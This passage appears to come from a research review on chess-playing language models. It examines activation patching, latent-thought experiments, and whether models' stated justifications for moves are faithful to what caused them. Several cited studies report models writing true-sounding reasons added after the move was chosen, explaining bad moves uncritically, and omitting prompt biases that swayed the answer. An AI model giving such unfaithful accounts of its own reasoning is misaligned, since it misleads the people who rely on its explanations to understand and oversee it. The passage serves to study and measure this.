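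The control with an unrelated donor is also hard to interpret. According to the appendix, copying the vector from a random board transferred "that board's move" in only 12 of 100 cases. If this means the random board's own best move, the result is puzzling, because a vector that contains a chosen move should transfer it from any donor. If it means the best move on the original paired board, 12 is roughly what chance would produce, since the model played that move in 10 cases without a patch. The second reading makes more sense. Under that reading, the control shows that the effect depends on which board supplied the vector, but it can't distinguish a copied board from a copied decision.

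Patching from several donor boards that differ from the receiver but have the same best move as each other would help show whether the patch transfers the board or only a decision. If it transfers only a decision, all of these donors should have the same effect. If it transfers the board, they might produce different probabilities for the other moves, or different answers when the model is asked what stands on a particular square.

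Nagar and Tan also tried to change whose turn it was. A probe could identify this from the model's vectors with perfect accuracy, even before reinforcement learning. They took the average difference between positions with X to move and positions with O to move, and added multiples of it at six different layers. The model never switched from an X move to an O move. Very large random vectors did disrupt its output, so the method could affect the model. The model didn't take the turn from that direction alone and, as with the patches, could still get it from the prompt.

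Davis and colleagues also included a condition called patching, with worse results. They took the vector from six tokens later in the same game and graded the output against the later board. The model put only 62.0% of its probability on moves that were legal on that board, and 55.0% on moves that were legal on the original board. Davis and colleagues suggest that the patch contained too much information. But they added a half-strength copy of the later vector to the existing one instead of replacing it, so the model received a mixture of two positions. These positions normally had different players to move, because six tokens are normally three half-moves. The result is therefore weak evidence about patching in the usual sense.

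### Latent thoughts in place of written reasoning

Kshirsagar's July 2026 experiment concerns latent thoughts, which are vectors that the model produces as steps in its reasoning. Normally, a model chooses a token, which becomes its next input. With a latent thought, the model skips this choice and uses its last internal vector as the next input. Supporters hope that such a vector can hold several possible continuations at once.

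Kshirsagar first trained Qwen3-14B to read a FEN, write an explanation in five sections, and give a move. He then replaced the first two sections, on king safety and checks, with two latent thoughts each. The model still wrote the sections on captures, threats and improvements in words. The battery covers this model before and after reinforcement learning.

The six conditions differ in what fills the four thought positions. The first two columns give legal-move rates on the same 100 chess positions. The last two come from a replication with 1,000 positions, which covers only the model after reinforcement learning.

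| Condition | What fills the four positions | Before RL, 100 | After RL, 100 | After RL, 1,000 | Readable replies, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% | 56.7% | 100% |
| Substitute | One average vector from 30 other boards, used four times | 48% | 58% | 56.5% | 100% |
| Noise | Random vectors as long as the average one | 48% | 60% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Ablate | Nothing, so the input is four positions shorter | 44% | 57% | 54.7% | 100% |
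| Length-matched ablation | Padding tokens | 39% | 53% | 46.1% | 83.3% |
| Zero | Vectors of zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% | 19.0% |

Kshirsagar concludes that neither version of the model relies on the content of its thoughts, and that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disturbances in them. He suggests that latent reasoning mainly helped by shaping the model's weights during training.

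The evidence for greater robustness comes mostly from the zero condition. The model kept 9 of its 58 legal moves (15.5%) after reinforcement learning, compared with 1 of 48 (2.1%) before. The difference of 13.4 percentage points has a 95% interval from 5.0 to 23.1 and remains statistically significant after correction for testing five conditions. However, the two versions lost almost the same number of legal moves, 49 and 47. Kshirsagar reports both comparisons but prefers the comparison of percentages because the models started from different levels.

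The column of readable replies suggests that the collapse is mostly a failure to answer in the required format. With zeros in the thought positions, only 190 of the 1,000 replies contained a move in that format, but 113 of those moves (59%) were legal, slightly more than the baseline's 56.7%. With padding tokens, the figure was 55%. The readable replies may, however, come from easier positions. The improvement from reinforcement learning may also be an improvement in following the format.

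Like a garbled FEN, a vector of zeros was something the model had never received, so we can't infer from the collapse whether the model needed the information in the real thoughts. The random vectors are a fairer test because they at least have a normal length.

#### What the larger sample adds

Removing the thoughts lowered the legal-move rate by 2.0 points, an effect that became statistically significant only in the larger sample. The average vector and the random vectors still made no significant difference, which Kshirsagar takes as confirmation that content doesn't matter.

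A difference that isn't significant can still be real. The published counts are enough to calculate 95% intervals for the fall in the legal-move rate:

| Condition | Legal only with the real thoughts | Legal only in this condition | Fall in the legal-move rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 11 | 9 | 0.2 points | −0.7 to 1.1 |
| Noise | 33 | 21 | 1.2 points | −0.2 to 2.6 |
| Ablate | 44 | 24 | 2.0 points | 0.4 to 3.6 |

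Random vectors could therefore be as harmful as removing the thoughts. To claim that two conditions are equivalent, a researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. Both the average vector and the random ones would pass with a limit of 3 points, but only the average vector would pass with a limit of 2. The larger sample rules out a big effect on legality, which the original 100 positions could not do.

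There is no such evidence for the model before reinforcement learning, because the replication left it out. Random vectors changed its chosen move in 18% of the original positions, twice as often as they did after reinforcement learning. None of the conditions repeated the baseline, so we can't tell how much of this is ordinary variation between runs. (The paper describes these comparisons as counting identical legal moves. Since the model's moves were legal only about half the time, the counts must include identical illegal moves as well.)

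The model may have seen some of the additional 900 positions during reinforcement learning. The original 100 came from a pool of 4,500, and the rest of that pool supplied the training positions. The larger sample uses the same shuffled order and includes the original 100, so the other 900 probably came from the training portion. This can't have helped the model much, as its legal-move rate was no higher than before, but it makes the replication less independent than its size suggests.

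#### Thoughts that hardly vary with the board

Kshirsagar also compared the thoughts from different positions. At each of the four places, the vectors were almost the same whatever the board was, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Using the average vector from 30 boards therefore removed very little information about the position, because the original vectors contained very little.

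A model might ignore thoughts that are full of information about the board, or its thoughts might contain almost none. The similarity scores favour the second possibility but don't prove it. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.992 still differ by about an eighth of that length, which could be enough to encode a few pieces. Another technique, which translates internal vectors into the words they are likely to lead to, produced mostly incoherent output from the thoughts, although in ordinary written explanations it could predict which piece the model was about to name about 94% of the time. Training a linear probe to read the board from the thoughts would be a more direct check.

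The training did little to encourage storing the board in the model's thoughts. During reinforcement learning, the reward could only adjust how the model produced the words after the thoughts. Kshirsagar tried a variant in which the reward could also adjust the thoughts, but it reached only 50% legal moves, compared with 61% for the main version.

In the discussion, Kshirsagar writes as if replacing a thought with one from a different board had also done no harm, but none of the six conditions tested this. The swap would probably be harmless, given how similar the thoughts are, but it's a different test. An average or random vector removes information about the position, while another board's thought supplies the wrong information. A model that used its thoughts would then tend to choose moves that suit the other board.

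#### The board was still in the prompt

The most important limitation is that the FEN stayed in the prompt in every condition, so the model could read it while writing the last three sections of the explanation and again while choosing the move. The model could therefore have relied on board information even though it was insensitive to the thoughts. The thoughts may be redundant with the FEN, or they may never have been a source of board information.

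The training history suggests that the model relied heavily on the written sections. It played legal moves in 46% of positions with one section replaced by thoughts, and in 48% with two replaced. When Kshirsagar replaced a third, the figure fell to 19%, and he stopped. That stage of training may have gone wrong, or the model may have lost text it needed.

The model also played too weakly for the tests to show whether better thoughts help a model find better moves. It found the engine's first choice no more often than random legal moves would. The results come from one author's preprint, with a single training run for each version of the model.

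Kshirsagar compares the battery with a study of Switch, a latent-reasoning model that solves mathematics problems. Random vectors lowered Switch's accuracy by 9.5 points, skipping the latent step lowered it by 19.0, and zeros lowered it from 100% to 33.3%. The order is the same as in the chess model, but the Switch researchers took it as evidence that the latent step does useful work. They tested only problems that the model had already solved using that step, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Part of the drop might have appeared even if they had just run the model again with some randomness. Still, the 9.5-point drop is larger than the one random vectors caused in the chess model.

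An experimenter could test whether latent thoughts carry the board by hiding the FEN once the model has produced them. In a transformer, a program can do this by blocking later tokens from attending to earlier ones. The experiment needs four conditions, combining a visible or hidden FEN with thoughts from the right board or a different one. If the model plays well from the right thoughts with the FEN hidden, the thoughts carry enough of the board to choose a move. If it also plays well from the wrong thoughts with the FEN visible, the board is available in both places and the model relies on the text when the two conflict. The experimenter would also have to remove the written sections, because the model could otherwise copy parts of the position into them before the FEN is hidden.

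## Whether the justification depends on the same information as the move

Language models can explain their chess moves, and people tend to read the explanation as an account of how the model chose. In the scholar's mate position, for example, a model might play Qxf7 and add that the bishop on c4 protects the queen. This explanation is true if the bishop does protect f7, fits the move if it gives a reason to play Qxf7 rather than another move, and is faithful if the bishop's protection helped determine the model's choice.

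A justification can have any of these properties without the others. "The knight on c6 defends e5" is true but gives no reason to capture on f7. If the bishop stands on b5, "the bishop protects the queen" fits Qxf7 but is false. It could still be faithful, because a model that misread the board might have played the move for that reason. A model that plays Qxf7 from memory of the opening can then use the board description to write a true, fitting sentence about the bishop, even though the bishop did not influence its choice.

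In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 chess studies published since 2023. Only six evaluated whether explanations were correct or useful, and only five evaluated whether they were faithful.

### Whether the claims are true

Truth is the easiest property to check, because a program can look up most facts about a chess position. *Hallucinations on the Board*, published in August 2026, describes a way to check whole paragraphs of commentary. One language model splits the commentary into claims, and each claim into smaller ones. A second model then checks the smaller claims with more than 15 chess tools, which can list the squares a piece attacks, play out a line of moves or run Stockfish.

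For example, "Qxf7 is mate because the bishop protects the queen" is true only if the move is mate, the bishop protects f7, and the second fact helps to explain the first. The judge has to confirm all three.

Six models explained 325 moves, given only the FEN and the move. Four of them also wrote commentary with access to the chess tools. These are the shares of small claims that failed the check:

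| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | |

The true error rates are probably higher. Four experienced players reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts. The players agreed 83 to 94% of the time when the judge rejected a claim, but only 14 to 57% when it accepted one. The comparison treated "mostly correct" as incorrect, which lowers the second range. The judge, GPT-5.4, was also grading some of its own commentary.

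The chess tools matter because a language model that grades commentary without checking each claim can score it highly even when much of it is wrong. The researchers found 264 commentaries in which at least half of the small claims were wrong, and an earlier method that grades this way still gave 39.8% of them at least four out of five for relevance.

None of this measures faithfulness, because the models explained moves the researchers had chosen for them. The commentary could be perfectly accurate without revealing anything about how a model chooses its own moves.

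The study does show how readily a model explains a bad move it is given. Of the 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticized 39 moves, and its published score implies that only 5 of those were among the bad ones. It therefore explained the other 36 bad moves without criticizing them. A model that can do this can presumably explain its own blunders the same way.

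### Whether the explanation identifies the move

Parfenova tested how closely GPT-4.1-mini's explanations fit its moves. The model chose a move for each of 200 Lichess endgame puzzles, rated 500 to 2000 in difficulty, and explained it under three prompts, which asked for a brief explanation, a calculation, or a lesson. Parfenova then masked the move in each explanation and gave the remaining text and the FEN to a decoder, a language model that had to guess the move.

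recoverability = moves guessed correctly / explanations

Suppose the explanation is "Qxf7# ends the game, because the bishop on c4 protects the queen." Strict masking hides the move itself. Maximal masking also hides squares, phrases that place a piece on a square, mentions of promotion, and direct descriptions of the move. It would leave something like "This ends the game, because the bishop protects the queen."

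GPT-4.1-mini solved only 7 to 9.5% of the puzzles, depending on the prompt, and only 41.5 to 58.5% of its moves were legal. This makes it possible to separate two questions: whether the explanation points to the move the model chose, and whether it points to the correct move. With strict masking, the decoders' first guesses were right this often:

| Decoder | Chosen move, brief | Chosen move, calculation | Chosen move, lesson | Correct move, range over the prompts |
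|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39.2% | 37.9% | 38.7% | 5.5 to 9.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.7% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 0.5 to 2.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.7% | 9.7% | 6.0% | 1.0 to 2.0% |

All three decoders recovered the chosen move more often than the correct one. Longer explanations didn't help much. The calculation prompt produced about 146 words on average and the brief prompt 44, but recovery rates were similar.

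The choice of decoder made a much larger difference. GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own moves about four to seven times as often as the other two models did. Its explanations might contain hints that only it can use. A simpler possibility is that it would often choose the same moves again without the explanation, since it originally chose them from the same positions. Parfenova ran the FEN-only control with the other two decoders but not with GPT-4.1-mini, so there is no baseline for its 38 to 39% recovery rate.

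#### The controls

The controls used 50 of the puzzles and combined the three prompts. A decoder's reply is "readable" if it contains a move, and an unreadable reply counts as a failed guess.

| Decoder's input | Llama: readable | Llama: chosen move | Llama: correct move | Qwen: readable | Qwen: chosen move | Qwen: correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEN only | 51.0% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
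| Explanation only | 20.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| FEN and strictly masked explanation | 43.6% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 36.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| FEN and maximally masked explanation | 42.3% | 7.3% | 6.0% | 45.0% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| FEN and explanation of a random other puzzle | 37.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 38.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| FEN and unmasked explanation | 87.9% | 68.0% | 11.3% | 82.6% | 73.7% | 11.3% |

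The unmasked explanations mostly revealed the chosen move. Once Parfenova hid the move, the explanations raised its recovery by less than three points over the FEN alone, and the intervals for these gains include zero.

The last column for each decoder complicates the finding that explanations point to the chosen move more than to the correct one. In these 50 puzzles, masked explanations raised Llama's recovery of the correct move from zero to 5.3 or 6.0%, a larger gain than for the chosen move. Qwen's rates for the two moves are identical under both masks. The numbers are tiny (2% is three explanations), but the pattern from the 200 puzzles almost disappears here.

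The low recovery rates are also partly due to replies with no readable move. Llama gave a readable move for only 43.6% of the strictly masked explanations in the controls, compared with at least 99.5% in the full experiment, so something besides the number of puzzles must have differed between the two runs. Counting only readable replies, Llama recovered the chosen move 9.2% of the time from the FEN alone and 16.9% of the time with a strictly masked explanation.

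Explanations that named a familiar endgame idea were easier to decode but not much more likely to support a correct move. In pawn endings, recovery was 54.8% when the explanation mentioned an expected idea and 25.9% when it didn't, while the share of correct moves was 14.0% and 11.1%, respectively. In rook endings, recovery was higher with an expected idea (52.0% versus 40.0%), but the share of correct moves was lower (9.2% versus 14.3%). Some of the difference in recovery in pawn endings may be due to leakage, because strict masking left words about promotion in 56.7% of a sample of 60 explanations, and such a word can be enough to identify the move in a pawn ending.

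#### Communication and cause

Recoverability measures how well an explanation communicates a move to a particular reader. If a harness picks a legal move at random and asks a model to justify it, the model might still write an explanation clear enough for any decent decoder to recover the move. But "I recognized the opening and played the usual move" could be completely faithful and not help a decoder that doesn't know the opening.

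The score also depends on the decoder's chess ability. In the scholar's mate position, a strong decoder would find Qxf7 from the FEN alone, so the explanation could not improve its score. A weak decoder might fail even with a good explanation. Parfenova describes recoverability as a behavioural proxy for faithfulness, not as direct evidence about the model's internal computation.

### Editing what the reason mentions

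To test whether the justification depends on the same information as the move, an experimenter has to change that information and record both the new move and the new justification. Suppose the model plays Qxf7 "because the bishop protects f7". The experimenter can reuse the decisive edit, which moves the bishop to b5, and the neutral edit, 2...d6, which changes something that was not part of the justification.

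It is better to record the claim, here that the bishop protects f7, than to compare exact wording, which would be misleading because a model can phrase the same reason in many ways. If the model writes "the bishop on b5 protects f7" after the decisive edit, it names the bishop's new square but makes the same claim, which is now false.

| Move | Stated reason | After moving the bishop to b5 | After 2...d6 |
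|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Both respond to the bishop's position | Both respond to something the original reason left out, or to any edit |
| Changes | Stays the same | The move responds to the bishop's position, but the stated reason doesn't | Something the reason leaves out affects the move |
| Stays the same | Changes | The model makes the same choice and finds another reason for it | The model has several reasons available, or its explanations vary from run to run |
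| Stays the same | Stays the same | Neither responds to the bishop's position. The model may be repeating a familiar move with its familiar explanation | The expected result if the bishop's protection of f7 is the real reason |

The result in the third row of the bishop column usually reveals a correct reason that the model added after choosing its move. In the original position, the model plays Qxf7 from memory, then looks for a justification and finds the bishop. The explanation is true and fits the move, so nothing in it looks wrong. With the bishop on b5, the model still plays Qxf7 but now writes that the queen attacks a weak pawn.

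The first row is the most encouraging result, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. A model could choose its move from the board and then read the board again to write the explanation, in which case moving the bishop would change both. The edit shows that the move and the explanation depend on the same information, but they may depend on it separately.

The experimenter also needs to count how often the move and the stated reason change together, not just how often each changes. In an invented example with 100 positions, a decisive edit changes the move in 80, the stated reason in 85, and both in 70. If the two changes were unrelated, both would still occur in about 68 positions (0.80 × 0.85 × 100), so knowing whether the stated reason changed barely helps predict whether the move did.

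The stated reason also varies when nothing relevant in the board description changes. Parfenova's 25-puzzle piece-shift test didn't measure this noise floor, so its low similarity scores can't be used to fill in this table.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a similar comparison to define faithfulness. Under its definition, a faithful explanation mentions the edit if the edit changed the decision and doesn't mention it otherwise. This works less well for a chess piece than for an added phrase that either matters or doesn't. If the bishop moves from c4 to b3, it still protects f7, so a faithful model should still play Qxf7 and mention the bishop. A strict reading of the definition would count that explanation as unfaithful, because it mentions the edited piece even though the move stayed the same.

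### Tests of stated reasons outside chess

Two papers from 2023 are the usual starting point for these tests. Turpin, Michael and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, biased the prompt, for instance by making (A) the right answer to every worked example. Models often switched to the favoured answer and gave reasons that didn't mention the bias. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited a model's written reasoning and checked whether its answer changed.

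A chess version of the first test could add the line "A strong player suggests Qxe5+" to the scholar's mate prompt. If the model switches to this blunder and explains that it wins a pawn with check, but doesn't mention the suggestion, the explanation leaves out what changed the move.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that this kind of test becomes less useful as models improve, because the bias no longer changes the answers of better models. They instead measure how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's behaviour on a similar input. They asked 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five predictor models then guessed each model's answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it.

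gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide, but the predictors still made most of their original errors.

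About 5 to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the men and women swapped places.

Mayne and colleagues also compared each model's explanations with ones written by other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better, even when the other model was stronger. This comparison is a useful control for chess because it addresses the weakness in the first row of the four-way table. If an outside commentator's explanation of Qxf7 predicts the model's next moves just as well as the model's own, then the model's explanation contains only what the commentator could have worked out from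 the board and the move.

Using this measure in chess would raise the same problem as using decoders. A predictor that plays well can often guess the model's next move without an explanation, while one that plays badly may not understand the explanation. Many of the heart disease questions take less expertise to follow than a chess variation.

Results on model size conflict. In two families of open models, Mayne and colleagues found that larger models generally gave more informative explanations, but found no clear trend among proprietary models. They cite two 2025 studies, one by Siegel and colleagues that found an improvement with size and one by Matton and colleagues that found the opposite.

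The experimenter can also ask the model which edit would change its answer, and then make that edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) evaluates such edits by whether they change the model's answer, how small they are, and whether they alter the evidence that people consider relevant. In the running example, a model that gives the bishop as its reason should be able to suggest moving the bishop to b5, and should stop playing Qxf7 once the bishop is there. This tests the model's prediction about itself, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide what the explanation implies.

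*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations that models write about themselves. One objection is that models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so a changed answer may not show that the edited information mattered. The neutral edit in the four-way table partly deals with this.

### The same checkmate on unrelated boards

Kshirsagar found that, before reinforcement learning, the chess model with latent thoughts declared checkmate in its explanations for 19 of the 100 test positions and was wrong every time. These explanations were very similar. On two unrelated boards, the model wrote that a white rook "delivers a perpetual check, trapping the Black King with no escape or defense," changing only the rook's square.

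The sentence would be wrong on almost any board, because perpetual check forces a draw. On the first board, a bishop gives check, and Black can block it with a knight. On the second, the black king isn't in check.

Kshirsagar collected 96 of these false explanations from the six-condition battery and compared every pair that came from different boards. The similarity score comes from the same text-matching function that Parfenova used:

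similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

The average was 0.68, compared with 0.27 for ordinary explanations of different moves. Both groups used the same section headings. Kshirsagar concludes that the model was repeating a memorized template instead of reasoning about each board.

The wording does look like a template, but comparing 0.68 with 0.27 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All the false explanations support the same conclusion, while the ordinary ones justify different moves. Checkmate also leaves little to write under headings such as captures and improvements. A fairer comparison would use explanations of real checkmates, but the test set contains none. If the model describes real mates in almost the same words, the similarity shows only that it has a standard way to announce mate, as many human players do.

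The 96 texts are also not independent, because they come from five conditions run on the same 100 boards. They may cover as few as 22 different positions.

Two details are better evidence that the stated reason didn't determine the verdict. In four of the conditions on the first board, the model declared mate, but the piece it named as giving mate varied. The position and the conclusion stayed the same while the reason changed, which is the third row of the four-way table. Also, in both printed examples, the first written section already treats the game as over and the rook appears only in the next section, so the model had committed to the verdict before it wrote down the reason.

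The verdict may still have depended on the board. The model declared mate on 19 boards and not on the other 81, so something about those 19 positions probably prompted it. An experimenter could test the explanation by removing the piece it names. If the model still declares mate and names a different piece, the removed piece wasn't the reason.

A grader who only reads the text could easily miss these errors. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) includes instructions for grading chess reasoning that give no credit for generic statements such as "this ends the game". Some of the template would earn no credit under those instructions. But the sentence about the rook names a specific piece and square, and a grader would have to check the board to find out it's false.

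### Reasoning written before the move

When a model gives its move first and explains it afterwards, the explanation can't have influenced the move. At best, it accurately reports the earlier computation. Reasoning written before the move is part of the model's input when it chooses, so an experimenter can edit the reasoning itself, as Lanham and colleagues did.

Parfenova has some evidence that text placed before a move affects it. Qwen2.5-32B scored every legal move in 50 puzzles, after reading the FEN and one of GPT-4.1-mini's explanations. Each cell gives the results for the brief, calculation and lesson prompts:

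| Text before the move | Correct move in the top three | GPT-4.1-mini's move ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| FEN only | 42 / 40 / 36% | 8 / 10 / 10% |
| FEN and maximally masked explanation | 36 / 42 / 36% | 12 / 10 / 14% |
| FEN and unmasked explanation | 36 / 38 / 36% | 50 / 40 / 60% |
| FEN and explanation of a random other puzzle | 26 / 22 / 30% | 6 / 4 / 8% |

Unmasked explanations strongly shifted the scorer towards the move they recommended, which was usually wrong. Explanations of other puzzles made the correct move less likely to reach the top three. The drops of 16 and 18 points for the brief and calculation prompts are statistically significant, but the 6-point drop for the lesson prompt is within ordinary variation. The FEN-only results in the first row also vary by 6 points, although they should be identical for the correct move if the puzzles are the same.

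Extra length is unlikely to explain the larger drops, because masked explanations of the right puzzle caused no reliable drop. But if the explanations borrowed from other puzzles still contained those puzzles' moves and squares, these could have caused the larger drops even if the reasoning had no effect. The scorer was also given another model's explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much GPT-4.1-mini depends on its own.

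Training can weaken the connection between a model's reasoning and its move. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways before applying reinforcement learning. One version was first trained to name the best move immediately. After reinforcement learning it played well, but its written reasoning was inconsistent with the moves it chose. Another version was first trained to write out the best line of four to six half-moves, with an estimate of the result. It played about as well, and its reasoning agreed with its moves.

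One plausible explanation is that the first version had learned to find a move without writing anything, so reinforcement learning could reward good moves regardless of what the reasoning contained. The second had learned to write out a sequence of moves.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues call reasoning faithful when it agrees with the move, but agreement doesn't show that the reasoning determined the move. A model that argues for Qxf7 and plays it may have been guided by its argument, or may have chosen Qxf7 before it started writing. Its argument clearly didn't determine the move if it argues for Qf3 and then plays Qxf7.

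Cutting the reasoning short helps to distinguish these cases. The experimenter stops the model after each sentence and makes it move. If it plays Qxf7 before writing anything, the reasoning wasn't necessary for that move. If it switches to Qxf7 just after writing that the bishop protects f7, that sentence probably contributed.

The experimenter can also change the sentence to "nothing protects f7" and let the model continue. If the model then retreats the queen, that would show that it uses the sentence. If it still plays Qxf7, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have corrected the mistake using the FEN, which is still in the prompt. Hiding the FEN after the reasoning would prevent this, but the model would then have to choose a move using only what the reasoning says about the board.

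*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses this stricter kind of test on question answering. A model answers a question from the explanation alone, then answers again after someone edits the explanation to support a different answer. In chess, this would test whether the written reasoning is enough to produce the move, but not whether the model relies on that reasoning when the board is also in the prompt.
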